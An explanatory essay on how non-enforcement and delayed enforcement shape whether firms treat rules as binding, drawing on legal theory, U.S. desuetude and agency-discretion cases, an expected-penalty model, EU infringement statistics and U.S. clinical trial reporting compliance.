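# How non-enforcement and slow enforcement affect whether firms treat rules as binding

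## When a rule is in force but nobody enforces it

Legislatures and regulators make more rules than officials can police. Some rules go unenforced for decades, others are enforced against only a few of the firms that break them, and cases can take years to finish. Lawyers use "enforcement discretion" to mean an authority's power to choose which breaches to pursue, and "forbearance" to mean deliberately holding back when it could act. Firms have to decide how to interpret the lack of enforcement. Developers of the most capable AI models now face that decision about legal duties to assess, disclose and report severe risks.

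Discussions of the subject tend to conflate three questions: whether the rule is legally valid, whether officials pursue those who break it, and whether the regulated party acts on it. A rule is live if a firm spends money, changes its conduct or takes advice because of it. The answers can differ for the same rule. Drivers ignore a valid speed limit, and a company may follow a guideline with no legal force because its insurer insists.

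### Validity and effectiveness

Philosophers of law have mostly argued about how a rule's validity relates to what happens in practice. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen gave the example of a thief who escapes although the law orders judges to punish every thief. The rule against theft still bound the thief, and it still binds the judge who cannot punish him. For Kelsen, calling a rule valid means that people ought to do what it prescribes, and no fact about what they actually do can establish that. But he also held that a rule is valid only while it belongs to a legal order that is, on the whole, effective.

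He later extended the condition to single rules. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from his *Pure Theory of Law*, he held that a rule nobody ever obeys or applies can lose its validity through a kind of negative custom. Effectiveness is still a condition of validity, not the reason for it, just as a man must eat to stay alive but living is not the same as eating.

In *The Efficacy Condition*, the Oxford legal philosopher Thomas Adams sets out and largely defends a reading of Kelsen on which a rule is effective if courts apply it or people obey it. A rule that firms follow for years without a single prosecution therefore counts as effective. Adams adds that people obey a rule only if the law carries weight in their decision, so conduct that happens to match the rule is not enough. A firm that runs safety checks for commercial reasons obeys a rule requiring them only if it would keep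 running them without those reasons, which is also a fair test of whether the rule still affects what firms do.

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that officials identify the law by accepted tests, such as enactment by a legislature. A rule that passes these tests is valid even if most people disregard it, unless the tests include a "rule of obsolescence" that strikes out rules that have long been ineffective. Only some legal systems have one. Hart also rejected the theory that calling a rule valid means predicting that officials will enforce it, because a judge who finds a rule valid is giving part of the reason for a decision. On this view, a lawyer who tells a client that no regulator is likely to act has not told the client whether the rule binds.

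So Kelsen and Hart disagree only about rules that people have neither obeyed nor enforced for a very long time. Courts have had to deal with a few such rules.

### Whether disuse can end a law

Desuetude is the doctrine that long disuse can end a law's force. Roman law recognised it, and Scots law keeps a narrow version that requires an established contrary practice as well as neglect. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in a case about restaurants.

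In 1872 and 1873, the legislative assembly of the District of Columbia made it a crime for restaurants to refuse well-behaved customers because of their race. Offenders faced a $100 fine and the loss of their licence for a year. Officials then licensed restaurants for 75 years without regard to either act. When prosecutors charged a restaurant company with turning away Black customers, one view in the appeals court was that disuse had made the acts unenforceable. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953). Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that repealing a law is as much the legislature's job as passing one, so the executive cannot amend a law by neglecting it. Congress could have repealed the acts at any time but had not. Douglas acknowledged the hardship of prosecuting innocent people under a forgotten law, but called it "only an ameliorating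 factor in enforcement", meaning that it could justify leniency but did not affect whether the law existed. The European Court of Justice took a similar position towards governments in Case 7/71.

According to a footnote in the opinion, when a statute is unclear about whether an agency has a power, the agency's long failure to claim it can be evidence that the legislature never granted it. Such a failure does not cancel a provision whose meaning is clear. When the case returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, that court found that the 1872 act no longer applied to restaurants, but only because the 1873 act had replaced it.

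West Virginia's highest court accepted desuetude in *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz* (1992). The manager of a family oil company had embezzled $395,515, and the owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz, offered him a choice between repayment and prosecution. The state bar's ethics committee asked the court to reprimand Printz, whose conduct also appeared to breach a 1923 statute against taking money in return for not prosecuting. In an opinion by Justice Neely, the court dismissed the charges and held the statute void to the extent that it stopped victims from seeking their own money back.

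A penal statute can lapse in West Virginia, Neely wrote, if it meets three conditions:

1. It forbids only conduct that is wrong because a statute forbids it, as opposed to conduct that is wrong in itself.
2. People have broken it openly and pervasively for a long period.
3. The authorities have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

Under the first condition, an old law against axe murder stays in force no matter how long prosecutors go without using it. The last reported prosecution under the 1923 statute was in 1938. Neely's underlying concern was fair notice, since it is unfair to single out one person after 20 years without a real prosecution. The legislature can revive a lapsed statute by passing it again.

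The same court, the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia, later applied these conditions to a business reporting duty. A 1981 law required dealers in precious metals and gems to record every purchase and report it to the police or the sheriff within 24 hours, and made any violation a felony. A grand jury in Fayette County indicted a pawnbroker under the law in 2001. The sheriff testified that he believed nobody had ever enforced it in the county, and the prosecution accepted that no business there was filing reports. In *State of West Virginia ex rel. Charles Canterbury v. Paul Blake* (2003), the court found that the law had fallen into desuetude in Fayette County and stopped the trial. By then the pawnbroker had closed his shop and faced two indictments.

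Few neglected business rules would qualify even in West Virginia. If most competitors comply, there is no pervasive violation, and an agency that is merely short of staff has no conspicuous policy of non-enforcement. One of the precedents Neely relied on also shows that a state can start enforcing a law it has long neglected. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's 1879 ban on contraceptives, largely because the state had almost never prosecuted anyone under it. Connecticut then began to prosecute. The Court struck down the ban in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) on constitutional grounds unrelated to disuse.

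### Why courts leave the decision to the agency

American courts usually refuse to order an agency to enforce a rule it has neglected. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas had petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to intervene, arguing that the states were using drugs for a purpose the agency had never approved. The FDA refused. Its commissioner thought the agency's jurisdiction was unclear and said it generally brought such cases only where there was a serious danger to public health or a blatant scheme to defraud. An appeals court ordered the agency to fulfill its statutory function, but the Supreme Court reversed.

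Justice William Rehnquist wrote that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. The agency must judge whether its staff would do more good pursuing this violation or another, whether it would win, and whether it has the resources to try, and it can judge these things better than a court can. When it does not act, it generally exercises no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, so a court has less to protect. Rehnquist also compared the refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which American courts have long left to the executive.

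Congress can override the presumption against court review of an agency's refusal to enforce by telling the agency when it must act. It did so in a labour statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue once he finds probable cause of a violation in a union election. Rehnquist left open what should happen if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it abdicated its responsibilities. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption was at odds with the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals while giving the agency's reasons considerable weight.

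An agency's decision not to enforce a rule does not change the duty of the party it leaves alone. *Heckler* settles who may second-guess the agency, and a firm that benefits from the agency's restraint gets no ruling that its conduct was lawful. The Court expressly declined to decide whether the FDA had jurisdiction over the execution drugs, and its argument from scarce resources assumes that there are more violations than an agency can pursue. Dowd points out in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, a short guide to the decision, that an agency's choice not to act does not prevent people or organisations with legal standing from suing.

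### Five kinds of silence

A firm that hears nothing from its regulator needs to know why, because the reason affects how long the silence will last and what liability the firm may still face.

| Kind of silence | Who chose it | Is non-compliance in the meantime a breach? | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislated delay | The legislature | No, if it postponed the duty; yes, if it postponed only the penalties | A date in the statute |
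| Lack of staff | Often nobody in particular | Yes | A larger budget, or a complaint too serious to ignore |
| Priority list | The agency | Yes | A new list, or a bad enough case |
| Published suspension | The agency or the government above it | Generally yes | The announced end date, or an earlier withdrawal |
| Written promise | An official, writing to a particular party | Generally yes | A change of mind or of government |

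Only the legislated delay changes the law, and firms can misread even that. A statute's duties may take effect before the regulator's power to fine does. Firms are bound by the duties in the interim, and whether the regulator can later punish a breach from that period depends on how the legislature wrote the transitional provisions.

An agency that lacks staff or follows a priority list can still pursue any breach. The FDA's stance on unapproved uses of drugs was an informal priority list, which showed which cases the agency would take first but gave nobody permission. A published suspension goes further, and American lawyers dispute how far an agency may go. In *The Enforcement Mess*, the law professor Zachary Price (2020) argues that federal officials may set priorities among offences and may drop an individual case for reasons particular to it, but may not license violations in advance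 or suspend a statute for whole categories of people. English kings once claimed such a power, and Parliament repudiated it in 1689. Price admits that the difference between setting priorities and making policy is often one of "mindset and degree".

On Price's account, then, suspending a rule generally does not stop the government from enforcing it later, and neither, with narrow exceptions, does promising not to enforce it. In 2020, however, the Supreme Court stopped the Trump administration from ending a forbearance programme for immigrants because the administration had not properly considered how far they had come to rely on it. Price regards the ruling as a one-off that the Court tailored to a charged election year. If he is wrong, forbearance will be harder to withdraw than the older cases suggest, and officials will have more reason to use it against laws they dislike.

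Some documents that look like lists of enforcement priorities can be interpretations of the rule itself. The FDA once published the levels of unavoidable contaminants, such as aflatoxins, that it would tolerate in food. Price reads this as the agency's interpretation of what counts as adulterated food. In the agency's view, a producer that stayed under the limit had broken no rule, so it was much safer than one that had broken a rule the agency was too busy to enforce.

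### What delay does to an expected penalty

A firm that cares only about money can turn all this into a rough sum. The approach goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime and punishment in the 1960s, and in its simplest form it reads:

expected penalty today = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty × discount for delay

The discount factor is 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the firm's annual discount rate and t is the number of years before it would have to pay.

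Suppose that complying with a rule costs a firm 8 million, and that breaking it carries a 10% chance of a 100 million fine. If the fine came immediately, the expected penalty would be 10 million, and the firm would do better to comply. If the case takes five years and the firm discounts at 10% a year, the expected penalty is worth only about 6.2 million today. The firm is then about 1.8 million better off breaking the rule, although the fine and the chance of incurring it have not changed. With these numbers, breaking the rule becomes the better choice once the enforcement lag, the time between the breach and the official response, exceeds about two years and four months.

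Delay can also raise the expected penalty. Liability may grow before the authority visibly acts, because the fine runs by the day, because each new sale is a further breach, or because the maximum fine depends on a turnover that has grown. If the fine in the example reaches 200 million by the fifth year, the expected penalty today is about 12.4 million, and complying is cheaper again. Complying becomes cheaper once the fine passes about 129 million. Delay lowers the expected penalty only when liability grows more slowly than the firm's discount rate. A limitation period, the time within which an authority must bring its case, can cap that growth, because the oldest breaches stop counting towards the fine once the period for them expires.

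The chance of a penalty is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and a few years without a case are weak evidence about it. If an authority has a 2% chance of acting in any given year, the chance that it acts within five years is nearly 10%. A firm should therefore expect to see no case in five years, even if the risk is large enough to justify the cost of compliance.

The model leaves out factors such as legal fees, customers' reactions and the possibility that a 100 million fine would bankrupt the company. It also predicts that larger fines deter more, but the evidence does not always support this. Safety improved at American plants after the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) penalised them, but the size of the penalty made little difference.

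### Three pictures of the firm that does not comply

One explanation is that many firms don't weigh the likely penalty against the cost of complying. In the 1980s, Robert Kagan and John Scholz drew on interviews with inspectors and senior enforcement officials at OSHA and the FDA to describe three views of companies that break rules. Each view suggests a different interpretation of non-enforcement.

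The first is the amoral calculator, the firm in the worked example, which breaks a rule when doing so is profitable. It uses the lack of enforcement to estimate how likely a penalty is and when it would come, and cuts its compliance spending accordingly. But it should also respond to accruing liability if its managers expect to still be at the firm when that liability comes due.

Kagan and Scholz's second type of firm is the political citizen, or principled dissenter, which is ordinarily willing to obey the law but breaks rules it considers arbitrary or unreasonable. It may comply with a rule it respects for years without being inspected, at least until it notices that its competitors have stopped complying. If it objects to a rule, it may take official inaction as agreement that the rule was foolish. When the agency finally brings a case, the firm may then accuse it of bad faith, even if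 the agency was only short of staff.

In the last picture, the firm is organisationally incompetent. It would comply if it could manage to, but nobody in charge has read the rule, or the people who have read it do not control the work. Such a firm reads nothing into a lack of enforcement because it does not notice it. When enforcement stops, the firm mainly loses a reminder, and a visit or a letter explaining the rule might do as much good as a fine. Some criminologists think that the two milder pictures are too lenient, and that corporations calculate more than they admit. The pictures can also fit different parts of one company. For example, the legal department may have estimated the likely cost of a penalty while the engineers have never heard of the rule.

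## European infringement proceedings against governments

Governments, like firms, can face enforcement when they break rules. European Union member states must carry out EU law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can take them to court if they do not. The Commission has published reports on its enforcement since the early 1980s, and it now brings far fewer cases than it did in 2004. This history makes it possible to compare what the courts have said about slow or reluctant enforcers with what happened when the Commission reduced its enforcement.

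### From a letter to a fine

An infringement proceeding is the Commission's procedure against a member state that it believes is breaking EU law. Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), it has three steps:

1. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice describing the suspected breach. When the European Commission wrote to Belgium about its drinking water laws in December 2025, it gave the Belgian authorities two months to respond.
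2. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it may issue a reasoned opinion, which explains why it considers the state in breach and sets a deadline for putting things right.
3. If the state misses that deadline, the Commission may refer the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court's first judgment usually only declares that the state has broken the law. If the state still does nothing, the Commission can send another letter, refer the case a second time under Article 260, and ask for a lump sum or a penalty for each further day of delay. The exception is for EU directives, which each state must write into its own legislation by a deadline. If a state fails to report that it has done so, the Commission can ask for penalties at the first referral.

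Few infringement cases reach the Court of Justice. The Commission opened 9,051 cases between 2012 and 2023, according to *Enforcing EU law* (2024), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. Of the 7,653 cases the Commission had closed by the end of that period, three-quarters ended at the first letter and only 3.5% reached a first referral to the Court of Justice. About two-thirds of all cases began automatically because a state had missed the deadline for putting a directive into national law. In the rest, officials had to decide whether a breach was worth pursuing.

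### France and the uranium rules

The dispute in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) arose from the Council's failure to complete a review of supply rules in the Euratom Treaty, which pooled the member states' work on nuclear energy. The treaty created a Supply Agency with first option on nuclear materials produced in the member states and the exclusive right to sign contracts for supplying them. After seven years, the Council, where the governments vote, was to confirm these rules or adopt new ones. That period ended on 31 December 1964, and the Council did neither.

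France had warned a month earlier that the legal position would become uncertain. The *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (1971), in which Karl Roemer advised the Court on the case, recounts that in November 1965 the French government told French companies, public and private, that the supply rules no longer applied. The French Atomic Energy Commission accordingly bypassed the Agency when it bought enriched uranium from Germany and plutonium from Canada and Italy, and when it agreed to supply about two tonnes of enriched uranium to an Italian agency. The European Commission learned of the deals mainly through inquiries in 1968. It opened formal proceedings in March 1970, under Euratom's equivalent of Article 258, and went to the Court a year later.

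France's main defence was that the rules had lapsed because the Council had not confirmed them. It argued that the power to confirm the rules would be pointless if failing to use it had the same effect. The Court answered that nobody may presume that treaty provisions have lapsed. The states had set up a Community of unlimited duration and given it real powers, which they could take back only through an express provision. The review clause contained no such provision. It allowed the Council to adapt the rules, and the old ones stayed in force provisionally until it did. A law that sets a deadline for reviewing a rule therefore does not make the rule expire on that date.

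France also argued that the other states applied the rules only on paper, and that the Commission itself let buyers of natural uranium deal directly with sellers and submit the contract afterwards. The drafters of the rules had expected a shortage of uranium, and there was now a glut. The Court accepted that the Agency's work had not produced a market price for the most sensitive materials. But it held that market conditions could make a rule less necessary for a time without making it any less mandatory. The Commission did not have to prove that France had harmed another state.

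The Court also rejected France's plea of uncertainty. France cited a 1970 judgment that it read as excusing a state left in an ambiguous position by an institution's inaction. The Court replied that France had ways to end the uncertainty, such as suing the Council for its failure to act.

Finally, France objected that the Commission had known France's position since 1965 and so could not sue over it in 1971. The Court held that the procedure has no fixed time limit, because the Commission must be able to decide how and when best to end a breach. It added that a late action "cannot have the effect of regularizing a continuing contravention". But the Court also noted that the Commission had learned of the contracts themselves only a few years before it sued. The case is therefore weaker authority than it first appears on regulators that know of a breach for years and do not act.

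The Commission had knowingly tolerated one breach. France had stopped sending it annual reports on uranium prospecting and reserves, and the Commission told the Court that it had not acted because the breach mattered little in practice. This was the only complaint the Commission lost. France published similar information elsewhere, and the Commission could not say what was missing and had never asked for more. France still had a duty to report, but the Commission's inaction had weakened its own case.

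After France had disregarded the rules for six years, the Court declared that the country had broken the treaty and ordered it to pay the costs. The Court could not yet fine a state; the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 later gave it that power. The French companies that had followed their government's advice were not parties to the case, but they had some reason to worry because the Commission argued that natural uranium contracts were void unless the buyer had submitted them to the Agency. The Court did not rule on that point.

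### The freedom not to sue

Outsiders cannot force the Commission to act. In Case 247/87, Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader, sued the Commission for not bringing proceedings against France over its banana market. The Court dismissed the action in 1989, holding that the Commission has a discretion that excludes any right of individuals to make it take a particular position. The European Court of Auditors describes this discretion as nearly absolute. The result is close to the American one in *Heckler v. Chaney*.

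*What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?* (Hofmann 2026) quotes two later rulings on the Commission's inaction. In a 1994 case against Germany, the Court held that the Commission decides when to sue and that its reasons for the timing cannot affect whether the action is admissible. A year later, the EU's lower court told a group of fruit businesses that the Commission does not breach the treaty by declining to sue. So a government cannot have a case dismissed because the Commission waited to bring it, and a trader harmed by the government's breach cannot challenge the Commission for declining to sue.

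### The fall in cases after 2004

Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, used case records and 24 interviews to find out why the European Commission began suing governments less often. The Commission sent 95 letters of formal notice in 1978, 1,952 in 2004 and 643 in 2018, a fall of 67% from its 2004 level. By their count, referrals to the Court fell 87%, from 259 in 2004 to a low of 34 in 2016. Meanwhile, the EU nearly doubled its membership.

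Their explanation is that the Commission held back from enforcement in return for political support. The Commission enforces EU law but also proposes new laws, and it needs governments to back its proposals. José Manuel Barroso became its President in November 2004. Interviewees recalled that prime ministers berated him at summits about cases his officials had opened without his knowledge, and that he began bringing a pilot's wheeled case full of briefings on infringements. Barroso and Catherine Day, whom he appointed to run the Commission's secretariat in 2005, brought the process under political control. They paused infringement decisions in the month before a summit. They also introduced EU Pilot, a confidential dialogue that officials had to hold with a government before opening a formal case, unless the case was over a missed deadline.

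EU Pilot changed who could stop a case. A commissioner had to approve each file, and the Commission's lawyers, who generally favoured going to court, lost their say over closing complaints. Complainants could not follow the exchange between the Commission and the government. Some officials stopped building cases that their superiors might shelve for political reasons. One former official said governments supported the reform "because they get off the hook".

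The Commission later struggled to reverse this forbearance. Advisers to Barroso's successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, found that EU Pilot also delayed cases they wanted to bring, and from 2017 the Commission used it only where it seemed useful. National ambassadors lobbied to keep it, including the Dutch ambassador, even though the Netherlands usually calls for stricter enforcement. An official recalled that the Dutch prime minister disliked reading in the newspapers that he had broken EU law. The number of cases that Commission officials open at their own discretion only partly recovered.

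The interviews are the best available evidence of motive, and 17 of the 24 interviewees had worked inside the Commission. But many were recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and some were lawyers whom the reforms had sidelined.

The numbers of new cases and referrals to the Court have stayed low. The Commission opened 529 cases in 2023 and referred 82 to the Court, according to *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits to people*, a press release republished by DevelopmentAid. In 2025 it opened 552 and referred 71, as Bonini (2026) reported in *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*. Both 2025 figures are more than 70% below those for 2004.

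In April 2026 the European Parliament voted by 416 to 190 for a resolution criticising the Commission's reluctance to go to court even over clear and persistent breaches (*Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Parliament also complained that the Commission had published no annual monitoring report for 2024, which broke a practice dating from 1983. In an annex to *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, the Commission promises more enforcement of single market rules.

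### Other explanations for the fall

The political scientists Tanja Börzel and Ulrich Sedelmeier have interpreted the figures as a sign that governments broke the law less. Kelemen and Pavone object that complaints to the Commission reached record levels after ten states joined the EU in 2004. National courts were also sending the Court of Justice more questions about conflicts between national and EU law.

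A more specific version is that governments had fewer new laws to break. Hofmann points out that the EU has adopted fewer directives since about 2009, so states have had fewer deadlines to miss. The number of new directives in a Commission's term of office accounts for about 75% of the variation in referrals between terms, and for 65% once he excludes cases over missed deadlines. The relationship is strong, but he has only about eight terms to compare, and anything else that changed around 2009 could produce the same pattern. Hofmann acknowledges that the drop in new directives cannot explain why the Commission almost stopped suing over breaches of the treaties themselves.

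His figures show a later break than Kelemen and Pavone describe. The Commission decided on roughly 1,200 referrals in Barroso's first term, slightly more than under his predecessor, and on only about 420 in his second, which began in 2009. Some of the difference arises because a case takes about two years to get from the first letter to a referral. But a break around 2009 fits the start of EU Pilot in 2008, or the euro crisis, at least as well as it fits the change of president in 2004.

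The Commission wrote in 2023 that crises, an ambitious agenda and limited resources had put increasing pressure on its enforcement work. The crises did take up its time, but a shortage of staff should have helped all governments about equally. Leaving aside cases about missed deadlines, almost the whole decline in referrals to the Court benefited the fifteen states that were members before 2004. On the same count, the Commission decided to refer Italy 92 times in Barroso's first term and 10 times between 2019 and 2024. This uneven decline also fits poorly with Kelemen and Pavone's account, because they describe a forbearance that the Commission extended to all governments.

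The Commission says it now solves problems earlier. The European Court of Auditors found that 74% of the EU Pilot dialogues closed between 2012 and 2023 ended with the state complying. *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, a 2022 reply to Kelemen and Pavone by Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli, describes daily letters, meetings and requests for information that never appear in the statistics. It also notes that new infringement cases rose by 13% in 2020. Massimo Condinanzi coordinates the Italian government's office for resolving infringement proceedings, so he knows these exchanges at first hand but is hardly neutral.

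Kelemen and Pavone accept that dialogue cleared up some misunderstandings. But officials could close a file without asking the Commission's lawyers whether the breach had ended, so a closed file is weak evidence of compliance. They also find no sign that the Commission dropped small cases to concentrate on big ones. The Court gives its most important cases to larger panels of judges, and it did not send infringement cases to those panels more often after 2004. The Commission kept winning about 90% of its cases, so it does not seem to have started choosing cases it was more likely to win.

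Private parties may also have taken over some of the enforcement. Individuals and companies can rely on EU law against a government in national courts, which can refer questions to the Court of Justice. The number of judgments on such questions has risen steeply while the number of infringement judgments has fallen. Hofmann argues that the Commission encouraged private suits to outsource part of its enforcement, though he thinks they make up for only part of the decline in its own enforcement. Kelemen and Pavone reply that the two kinds of enforcement had grown together for decades, and that a deliberate shift to private suits would itself need a political explanation.

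Several of these explanations are probably right. Fewer directives meant fewer automatic cases, while EU Pilot kept many discretionary cases from being opened. Forbearance very likely explains some of the fall in discretionary cases, but the figures cannot show how much. A government that watched only the totals could not have known whether the Commission was short of staff, satisfied or trying to win goodwill, so it could not have judged how long the restraint would last.

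### How long the surviving cases take

The Commission sets itself time limits for each stage, which do not bind it legally. The European Court of Auditors compared them with its performance in 2023:

| Stage | Commission's target | Average in 2023 | Share over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to first letter or closure | 1 year | 1.7 years | 48% |
| EU Pilot dialogue | 9 months | 28.4 months | 65% (dialogues begun since August 2020) |
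| First letter to referral or closure, missed deadlines for directives | 1 year | 1.6 years | 72% |
| First letter to referral or closure, other breaches | 3 years | 3.3 years | 48% |
| First judgment to second referral or closure, other breaches | 18 months | 42.8 months | 71% |

The 2023 averages are somewhat inflated because the Commission cleared many old files that year. But the Commission caused most of the delays in EU Pilot. Governments answered its questions in about nine weeks on average, and the Commission then took more than a year to assess the answers.

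One complaint about France shows how delays at each stage add up. In December 2012 the Commission received a complaint that French law breached the rules on free movement for EU citizens and their families. It held an EU Pilot dialogue, which ended in January 2015 without resolving the issue, and did not open a formal case until July 2019, more than six years after the complaint. France changed its law in May 2021, and the Commission closed the complaint ten years after receiving it.

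Penalties come later still. Between the Maastricht Treaty and the end of 2023, the Court imposed them in 47 cases. In 31 of these, the state changed its law, on average 1.3 years after the penalty, and payments totalled €258.9 million. In the other 16, the breach was still going on at the end of 2023, and states had paid €1.41 billion, more than €1 billion of it by Italy. In six of those cases, the state had been paying for over eight years. The Commission says this is because some rulings cover many separate breaches or require new infrastructure that takes years to build.

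Condinanzi and colleagues give the example of waste management in Campania, the region around Naples. The Court imposed a penalty on Italy eight years after the Commission had opened proceedings and at least a decade after the events. When Condinanzi and colleagues wrote, Italy had been paying it for seven years despite considerable progress in the region. They doubt that people who are working to fix a problem will regard such a penalty as legitimate.

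### Whether governments complied less

Nobody has shown directly that the fall in cases made governments less law-abiding. A test would need a count of breaches that did not depend on how hard the Commission looked for them, and Hofmann considers the true state of compliance almost impossible to measure. The Commission's case numbers are a particularly bad guide because they may be least likely to capture the most determined resistance. Studies he reviews find that the Commission is less likely to pursue a breach when the government strongly objects to the rule.

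The remaining evidence is indirect. Between 2012 and 2023, member states missed 5,902 of 20,076 deadlines for writing directives into national law, or nearly 30%. The European Parliament puts the current average delay for single market directives at 11.9 months. These figures show that non-compliance is common but don't show whether it has grown. They also concern missed deadlines, a type of breach for which the Commission still opens cases automatically.

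The clearest change is in how often the Commission acts on complaints against governments. It took up 26.6% of complaints in an EU Pilot dialogue or a formal case in 2012, but only 5.4% in 2023, according to the European Court of Auditors. A government that weighed its risks like the firm in the worked example would have noticed the drop, but no study establishes how many did. Weak evidence suggests that governments respond to costs. Referrals over missed deadlines fell sharply around the time that the Lisbon Treaty allowed penalties at the first referral, and Hofmann suggests that states may have become more punctual because they expected to pay. The fall in the number of directives makes this evidence harder to interpret too.

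Even a firm answer about governments would apply only partly to companies. Governments nominate the Commission's President and vote on its proposals, so they can offer their enforcer something it badly wants, which few companies can do. Governments also usually accrue little liability while a breach goes unpunished, because outside the cases over missed deadlines, the Court penalises a state for disobeying its first judgment, however many years the breach had already lasted. EU authorities can fine a company for the original breach. However, a company's managers can often change its conduct with a single decision, whereas a government may need a vote in parliament or a new waste plant.

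## Clinical trial results and fines that were never collected

American law directly requires companies to publish the results of clinical trials, and those that don't can be fined an amount that grows each day. Congress imposed this requirement in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Earlier that decade, the public had learned that the drug company SmithKline Beecham concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, a reprint of a 2026 article from the magazine Undark, recounts the case. The FDA is responsible for enforcing the requirement, but by mid-2026 it had never fined anyone for breaking it.

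### The duty and the daily fine

The law covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices regulated by the FDA. It excludes feasibility studies of devices and phase 1 drug trials, which are the earliest tests in people. The duty falls on the trial's "responsible party", usually the sponsor (the company, university or hospital that began the trial). According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, a sponsor can pass the role to the lead researcher.

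The responsible party must register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, and submit a summary of the results within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. It can get more time in some cases, such as when the FDA has not yet approved the product. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the act covered. A final rule that took effect on 18 January 2017 settled most of these disputes, and the first results under it were due a year later.

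The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 a day. Inflation has since raised the daily maximum to $14,724 per trial, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres. CU Anschutz's *Q & A*, a guide for researchers at a Colorado medical campus, explains that when a sponsor misses its deadline, the daily fine starts only if the sponsor has still not fixed the breach 30 days after the FDA issues a formal notice.

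A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $4.9 million for a single trial. A sponsor that waited years for a notice and then reported within 30 days would risk one flat penalty of at most $10,000, before adjustment for inflation. In the expected-penalty model, liability barely grows until the FDA sends a notice, so a sponsor that cares only about money has little reason to report before then.

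### How many sponsors reported

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) published the first full count under the final rule in The Lancet, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. The three Oxford researchers downloaded the whole registry repeatedly between March 2018 and September 2019 and wrote software to identify the trials that were required to report results. They excluded any trial for which they could not tell from the public data whether the law applied.

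Of 4,209 trials due by 16 September 2019, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues found no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the rule.

Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had, after adjusting for features such as the trial's phase and how many trials the sponsor had registered. Experience mattered even more, since sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time.

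Long and Fox extended the count to September 2022 in *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007 on Clinical Trial*, a conference poster from the consultancy Envision Pharma Group. By their figures, companies had reported 49% of their due trials on time, against 36% for universities, individuals and community organisations, but each group had eventually reported about 73%. DeVito and colleagues had already noticed one reason the gap closed, which was that companies hurried to meet the deadline, but their trials that missed it were more likely than other sponsors' late trials to stay unreported.

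| Date of count | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| September 2022 | 13,914 | 41.5% | 73.5% |
| October 2023 | 19,429 | not given | 77.7% |
| Early 2026 (FDA's own analysis) | not given | not given | 70.4% |

The 2023 figure comes from a public tracker run by DeVito's group, as quoted in Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*. The tracker's estimate of missing results had fallen to around 20% by 2026, whereas the FDA's figure (2026) was 29.6%. The two analyses probably cover different trials. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the FDA did not disclose what period it examined.

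The rise in the share of trials with any results reported is weak evidence that sponsors became more law-abiding, because late results accumulate as trials age. The on-time share is a better measure, and it hardly changed between 2019 and 2022. There is little newer evidence on timing. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took more than a year on average to post results, but the law allows some of those delays.

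Campaigners often add up the fines the FDA could have collected if it had enforced the rule strictly. DeVito and colleagues estimated over $4 billion by September 2019, and the tracker's total had passed $120 billion by 2026. But most late sponsors never received a formal notice, so the daily fines never began and the sponsors do not owe the money.

### A duty that the agencies had denied

Some sponsors could rely on an official exemption as well as on regulators' silence. From 2016, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, held that sponsors did not have to report results for trials completed between 2007 and 2017 if the FDA had not approved the product by the time the trial ended. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that HHS applied this exemption even if the FDA approved the product later.

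Charles Seife, a journalism professor, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, sued in December 2018. In *Seife v. HHS* (2020), a federal court in New York held that the 2007 act unambiguously required sponsors to report these results once the FDA approved the product. Ropes & Gray's *Federal District Court Holds Clinical Trial Sponsors Must Submit More Data* (2020) warned that the ruling could be a heavy burden on sponsors who had relied on the exemption, since they might now have to report nearly ten years' worth of results.

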